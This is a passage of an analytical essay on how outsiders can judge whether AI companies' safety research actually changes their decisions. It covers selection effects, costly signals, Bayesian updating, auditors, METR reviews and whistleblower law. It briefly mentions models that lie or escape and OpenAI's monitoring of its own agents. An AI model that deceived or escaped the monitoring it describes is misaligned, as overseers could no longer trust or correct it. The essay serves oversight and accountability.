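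The two sides' interests differ in size and in what they reward, so they don't cancel out. An engineer whose shares are worth millions risks more by calling for a pause than a philosopher does by writing one favourable article about AI. But a critic who dismisses Anthropic's arguments because of financial interest alone must also dismiss many of the arguments against Anthropic.

### How an organisation can rationalise when its members do not

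An organisation can rationalise its decisions even if every member reasons carefully and says what she thinks, because it chooses its members.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, recruited its thirty safety researchers from 120 equally able candidates. Half of the candidates thought AI companies should slow down, and half thought a careful company should press on. Most of the first group didn't want to work there, so Larkfield hired only 6 of them, along with 24 from the second group. Over three years, 3 people from each group left. The share who favoured slowing down fell from 50% of the candidates to 20% of the hires, and then to 12.5% of those who remained (3 out of 24). Larkfield then promoted three researchers who worked well with the product teams, and all three happened to favour pressing on.

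When a journalist asks whether Larkfield should slow down, its safety managers unanimously say no. They are sincere, and none of them has changed her mind to suit the company. But the journalist can learn almost nothing from their agreement about whether Larkfield should slow down, because people who disagreed mostly turned down the job, resigned or missed promotion. If the chief executive says he is pressing on because his safety experts advise it, their advice is not what caused his decision. He would have pressed on anyway, and the company's hiring and promotions ensured that the experts would agree with him.

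Resignations on principle can make this worse. Kokotajlo and Coxon showed that they were willing to act on their beliefs by leaving, but the colleagues who remained were, on average, more comfortable with staying. A public resignation may still do more good than private dissent if it puts pressure on the company from outside. The same process affects the companies' opponents. A campaign group that believes AI will kill everyone attracts people who already think so, and the few who become more hopeful may leave for other work.

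An organisation can select projects in the same way it selects people. Suppose Larkfield's researchers propose ten studies, five of which might show that a model is unfit for release. If managers approve only the other five, every published result will be honest, but the company's research as a whole will still be misleadingly reassuring. The managers need not intend this. They may think the approved studies are more practical, much as the tobacco council could present basic cancer research as a worthy use of its money.

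Safety researchers inside companies can answer that they don't need to win every argument to do useful work. Product teams may resent a month's delay far more than the loss of 5% of the company's computing power, and that 5% could support a great deal of research. If the safety team takes the computing power instead of the delay, both teams get something they value and give up something they can accept losing. The trade is good if the research later makes AI systems safer, at Larkfield or elsewhere. But safety researchers also learn which requests the company will grant, and after a few years they may stop asking for delays without ever deciding that delays are unnecessary.

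## How to tell whether safety work affects decisions

The five tests below use dates, costs and documents to help an outsider judge whether a company acts on its safety research, because the researchers' sincerity can't settle that question. The tests apply to research projects, company policies and proposed laws.

| Test | Question | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping point | Could a result have stopped the project, and did the company name that result in advance? | The company published a threshold and a required response before the test | The company decides what a result means after seeing it |
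| Cost | Did acting on the result cost something? | Lost sales, a late product, blocked customers | A new committee or a longer report |
| Publication | Does the company publish unwelcome findings? | It reports that its own model lied or escaped | It publishes only reassuring results |
| Outside check | Can someone the company neither pays nor selects check the claim? | A checker has a right of access | The company chooses, pays and can dismiss the checker |
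| Equal rules | Does the company support rules that would bind it as well as its rivals? | It backs a law that would limit its own plans | It backs only rules that it already meets or that mainly hurt others |

If a company's safety results have all revealed no problems, the company has not had to give anything up because of them, so its record is not evidence either way about whether it would.

Timing matters most for the stopping point, because anyone can explain a result after seeing it. OpenAI defined its Critical threshold for hacking before Astra existed, so the delay of Astra passes the test. A similar case at Anthropic is still open. The company's policy contains a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI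 in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. Anthropic will pass the test if it agrees with Cotra and changes its plans, but not if it redefines the threshold.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz doubts that the policy will bind the company much. Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, and he calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, when Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, the main version history on its website did not explicitly mention the change, and readers had to open a linked document to see the edits marked. Outsiders should therefore keep dated copies of such policies.

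Publication is harder to judge, because outsiders rarely see what a company has left out. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a partial exception. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read both versions and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. The public statement wasn't false, since it matched the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR the private version and letting it describe the difference.

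### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a difficult action can reveal something that words can't. Employers can't directly see how able a job applicant is. If able students find a degree easier to earn, they will get one and weaker students won't bother. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. They couldn't do this if the degree were equally hard for everyone.

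Suppose that delaying a model by four months would cost an AI company $400 million in sales and earn it goodwill worth $100 million. A company that cares only about profit would lose $300 million by waiting, so it releases the model on time. A company that also puts a value of $350 million on the harm it would avoid comes out $50 million ahead, so it waits. Outsiders can tell the two companies apart by whether they delay. But if the goodwill were worth $450 million, both companies would wait, and outsiders couldn't tell which one cared about the harm, despite the same lost sales.

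The best signals therefore cost a lot and bring little applause, as Anthropic's strict biological filters do.

### How far a cancelled release should change a belief

Suppose an outsider thinks a company's safety work is equally likely to constrain its decisions or to be only for show. The company then cancels a release, citing a safety finding. To decide how far to change her mind, she has to estimate how likely the cancellation was in each case. She might estimate a 30% chance if safety work constrains decisions and 5% if it is only for show.

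Imagine 200 such companies, 100 of each kind. Of the constrained companies, 30 cancel a release, and of the others, 5 do. So 30 of the 35 companies that cancel are constrained, and her belief should rise from 50% to about 86%. She can reach the same answer by multiplying her starting odds by the ratio of the two chances:

1 × (30 ÷ 5) = 6, or odds of six to one

Now suppose that cancelling a release brings such good publicity that 20 of the 100 decorative companies would do it too. Then only 30 of the 50 companies that cancel are constrained, so her belief should rise only to 60%.

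| What the outsider sees | Chance if safety work constrains decisions | Chance if it is decoration | Belief that it constrains decisions, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cancelled release | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| A cancelled release, when publicity is valuable | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| A statement that safety comes first | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| No cancelled release, when publicity has little value | 70% | 95% | 42% |

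A statement that safety comes first barely changes the odds, because almost any company would make it. Ten such statements would raise her belief to 63% if they were independent, but the same press office probably wrote all ten. At the 5% figure, two cancelled releases would raise her belief to 97% if they were independent, but by much less if a single lawsuit prompted both.

People who start with different opinions can use the same figures. With 30% and 5%, a critic who thought there was a 10% chance that the company was constrained should raise that estimate to 40%, and a defender who started at 90% should raise theirs to 98%.

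All these percentages are invented, and too few releases have been cancelled to estimate real ones. OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, so the second figure should be well above 5% in that case. An outsider who wants to avoid motivated reasoning could choose her figures from a description of the event before learning which company was involved.

### Who can check a company's claims

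Anyone can score a company's published documents without its permission, as SaferAI does. But when SaferAI gave Google DeepMind a low score in 2025, the company replied that the assessment did not cover all its safety work, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Only someone with access to private information could tell whether that reply was justified.

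| Checker | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors, as proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* | Probably the company, until someone finds a better arrangement | The company | The auditor or the company, in summary or with redactions; the board sees everything |
| METR | Donors; companies also provide free use of their models | The company | METR, after the company has removed private information |
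| Embedded evaluators | Donors, if METR does the work | The company | Depends on the terms the company agrees to |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The company, mostly voluntarily | The institute, under agreements that are mostly confidential |
| Whistleblowers | The employee, who risks her career | Nobody, since she already has it | The employee, though the law mainly protects reports to officials |

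In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors check companies' safety claims and compare their practices with outside standards. They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, at which auditors would see more private information and examine the whole organisation. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth, so even in a very good audit today, auditors have to take some things on trust.

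The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first audits at the lowest level. Three of the paper's co-authors work at METR, so this modest praise isn't independent.

The main weakness of private auditing is how auditors are paid. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want auditors to be supervised by a body whose standards the government approves.

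They openly expect audits to help companies win customers and investors. Honest auditing could therefore make AI development more acceptable and speed it up. It would also make safety-washing harder, because customers could tell a company with good safeguards from one that only claims to have them.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It still depends on companies' goodwill, because a company that dislikes one review can refuse the next.

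METR has still published criticism of a company's safety claims. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. The review shows that METR can publish unwelcome criticism, but a company would probably find it harder to accept a finding that its model was dangerous, and this case doesn't show what would happen then.

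In a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, the companies decided which private evidence METR could reveal but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

In the next large study of Anthropic, METR researchers spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative.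 METR had kept the right to tell readers about the removal.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish said the deleted material was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that deleting it made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but they would lead Anthropic to delete the same passages, so an outsider can't tell which mattered more. A second group with access to the full evidence could at least judge whether METR had interpreted it well.

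A company could also let someone else choose its reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, as thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed two parts of that report, but Anthropic decided what METR could access.

Amodei and Altman have both promised to accept embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could watch managers make a decision, whereas most reviewers see only the report that follows. But they might make friends at the company, and the company could remove them. They would be more independent if they served a fixed term that the company couldn't cut short, and if their contract let them publish a warning without permission.

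Government institutes don't need a company's money, and they have found problems that developers then fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. They nevertheless argue against making governments the main auditors, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and because this would concentrate too much power over AI in one place. Britain's AI Security Institute published an unwelcome finding about Astra, but it can't force a company to hand over a model. Unlike a private auditor, a government could change that by passing a law.

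Whistleblowers are the only checkers on the list who need no new access. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. It also requires an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. The protection is narrow enough that an engineer like Coxon, who trained models and took his worries to the public, might not have qualified. Secrecy agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign can also silence people whose warnings would break no law.

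### Navaie's rules for safety research

Outside checking could begin earlier, with the research itself. In July 2026, Navaie proposed a code of eight duties for safety researchers. They would register their plans before an experiment, publish failures as well as successes, disclose who paid them, and get an independent team to try to refute any major safety claim. They would also keep a list of what they don't know and state what decisions their results could support. The duties grow with the stakes. An early idea would need little more than clear labelling, while a claim that a company used to justify a release would have to meet the whole code.

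Navaie accepts that researchers must sometimes keep details secret, but he wants a committee to approve each restriction. The committee would include someone unconnected with the study, and its members would sign a public entry giving the reason for the restriction and a date for reconsidering it. Outsiders could appeal to a new committee. Under this procedure, Anthropic would have had to explain its deletions from METR's report to people it didn't employ.

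He also proposes using a lottery to select some claims for independent checking, so that companies can't steer checkers towards their best work. Suppose a company gains $1 million from an exaggerated claim and loses $10 million if a checker exposes it. If checkers always spot exaggeration, checking more than one claim in ten makes exaggeration unprofitable. To pay for the checks, he suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims.

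Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers, in four groups, against the code. Every group got zero for fully reporting failures and conflicts of interest, and for structured accounts of uncertainty. On independent checking, three groups earned partial credit and only the papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation got zero, though Navaie writes that scores were near zero throughout. The sample was small, and one author did most of the scoring. Several of the papers are also years older than the code, so the scores reflect past practice more than current practice.

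Navaie's code would help with the tests of publication and outside checking, but it would do less to stop safety work from being decoupled from decisions. A researcher at Larkfield could follow every rule, and the chief executive could still release the model on the planned date. Navaie also admits that a company adopting the code alone would take on burdens that its rivals avoided.

### The tests applied to two cases

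OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents is a technical safety project, and Anthropic's draft federal bill is a governance proposal.

| Test | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping point | Mostly passes: an alert can stop a training run, under a rule OpenAI announced in August | Partly passes: the bill names the risks that could block a model, but sets the bar very high |
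| Cost | Passes: monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches | Unclear: outside checks cost money, but Anthropic already does much of what the bill requires |
| Publication | Passes: outsiders published weaknesses they had found | Mostly passes: developers would have to publish test results |
| Outside check | Partly passes: the reviewers were outsiders, but OpenAI granted their access | Partly passes: evaluators would register with the government, but developers could pay them |
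| Equal rules | Not shown: the monitoring rule binds only OpenAI | Partly passes: it would bind the largest rivals too, but would override stronger state rules |

The monitoring project does well because its results can interrupt something valuable, as they did in September. The outside review was small. According to METR, two people spent three weeks on it. OpenAI could do better by letting the reviewers confirm that the repairs work and by supporting a law that requires similar monitoring at every large developer.

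Good monitoring probably also allows OpenAI to keep running agents that it would otherwise have to switch off. The five tests can show that safety work affects a company's decisions, but a project can pass them and still help the company build more powerful AI.

The draft bill does less well on these tests, mainly because the power to block a model might never apply. The promised revision would probably do better if it set a threshold the government could use in time, stopped developers from choosing their evaluators, and removed state powers only where it replaced them with equally strong federal ones.

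### Whether evidence can refute the charge

A critic who dismisses all of a company's restraint as publicity can't use a lack of restraint as proof that its safety work is for show. The undecided outsider's belief that the company is sincere would rise from 50% to 86% if it cancelled a release, and fall to 42% if it didn't. She expects a cancellation 17.5% of the time, so the larger but rarer rise exactly balances the smaller but more common fall. If she thought a cancellation was equally likely whether or not the company was sincere, she would learn nothing from either outcome. Some critics make this mistake when they treat every pause as publicity and every release as proof, which means nothing a company did could count in its favour.

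Defenders can make the same mistake by treating a pause as proof of caution and a release as proof that the model was safe. Neither side can refute the other's view of people's motives, but each can say what it would expect a company to do if its own view were wrong.

A critic who says that companies ignore safety findings should count it against her view if a company:

- gives up a profitable model for good because of a test result, without a lawsuit or an accident forcing it to
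- crosses a threshold it named in advance and does what it promised
- lets a checker it didn't choose publish a damaging result
- campaigns for a law that would slow its own next model

Restraint that a company keeps quiet about would be especially strong evidence, because publicity can't have been the motive. Outsiders might learn of it years later from court documents or former staff. Some of the 2026 delays already count against the claim that safety findings never change anything.

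The view that safety work affects a company's decisions loses support if the company raises a threshold as its models approach it, repeatedly overrules its safety staff, or opposes a law that would make its own promises binding. Anthropic's replacement of its threshold for automated research in February 2026 is evidence against the view, even if the company had good reasons. Defenders also can't answer every complaint by appealing to secret information, because a company that wants credit for what it does in private has to let someone independent examine it.

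Some critics will say that a company's restraint only makes AI development more acceptable. This charge, legitimation, is separate from the question of whether safety work affects decisions, and critics who base it on a company's restraint have accepted that the company holds back.

Both sides could make their predictions before the next important decision. Anthropic's promised report on the acceleration of its research is a good opportunity. Before reading it, a critic could write down which response to Cotra's claim would improve her opinion of the company, and a defender could write down which would lower his.
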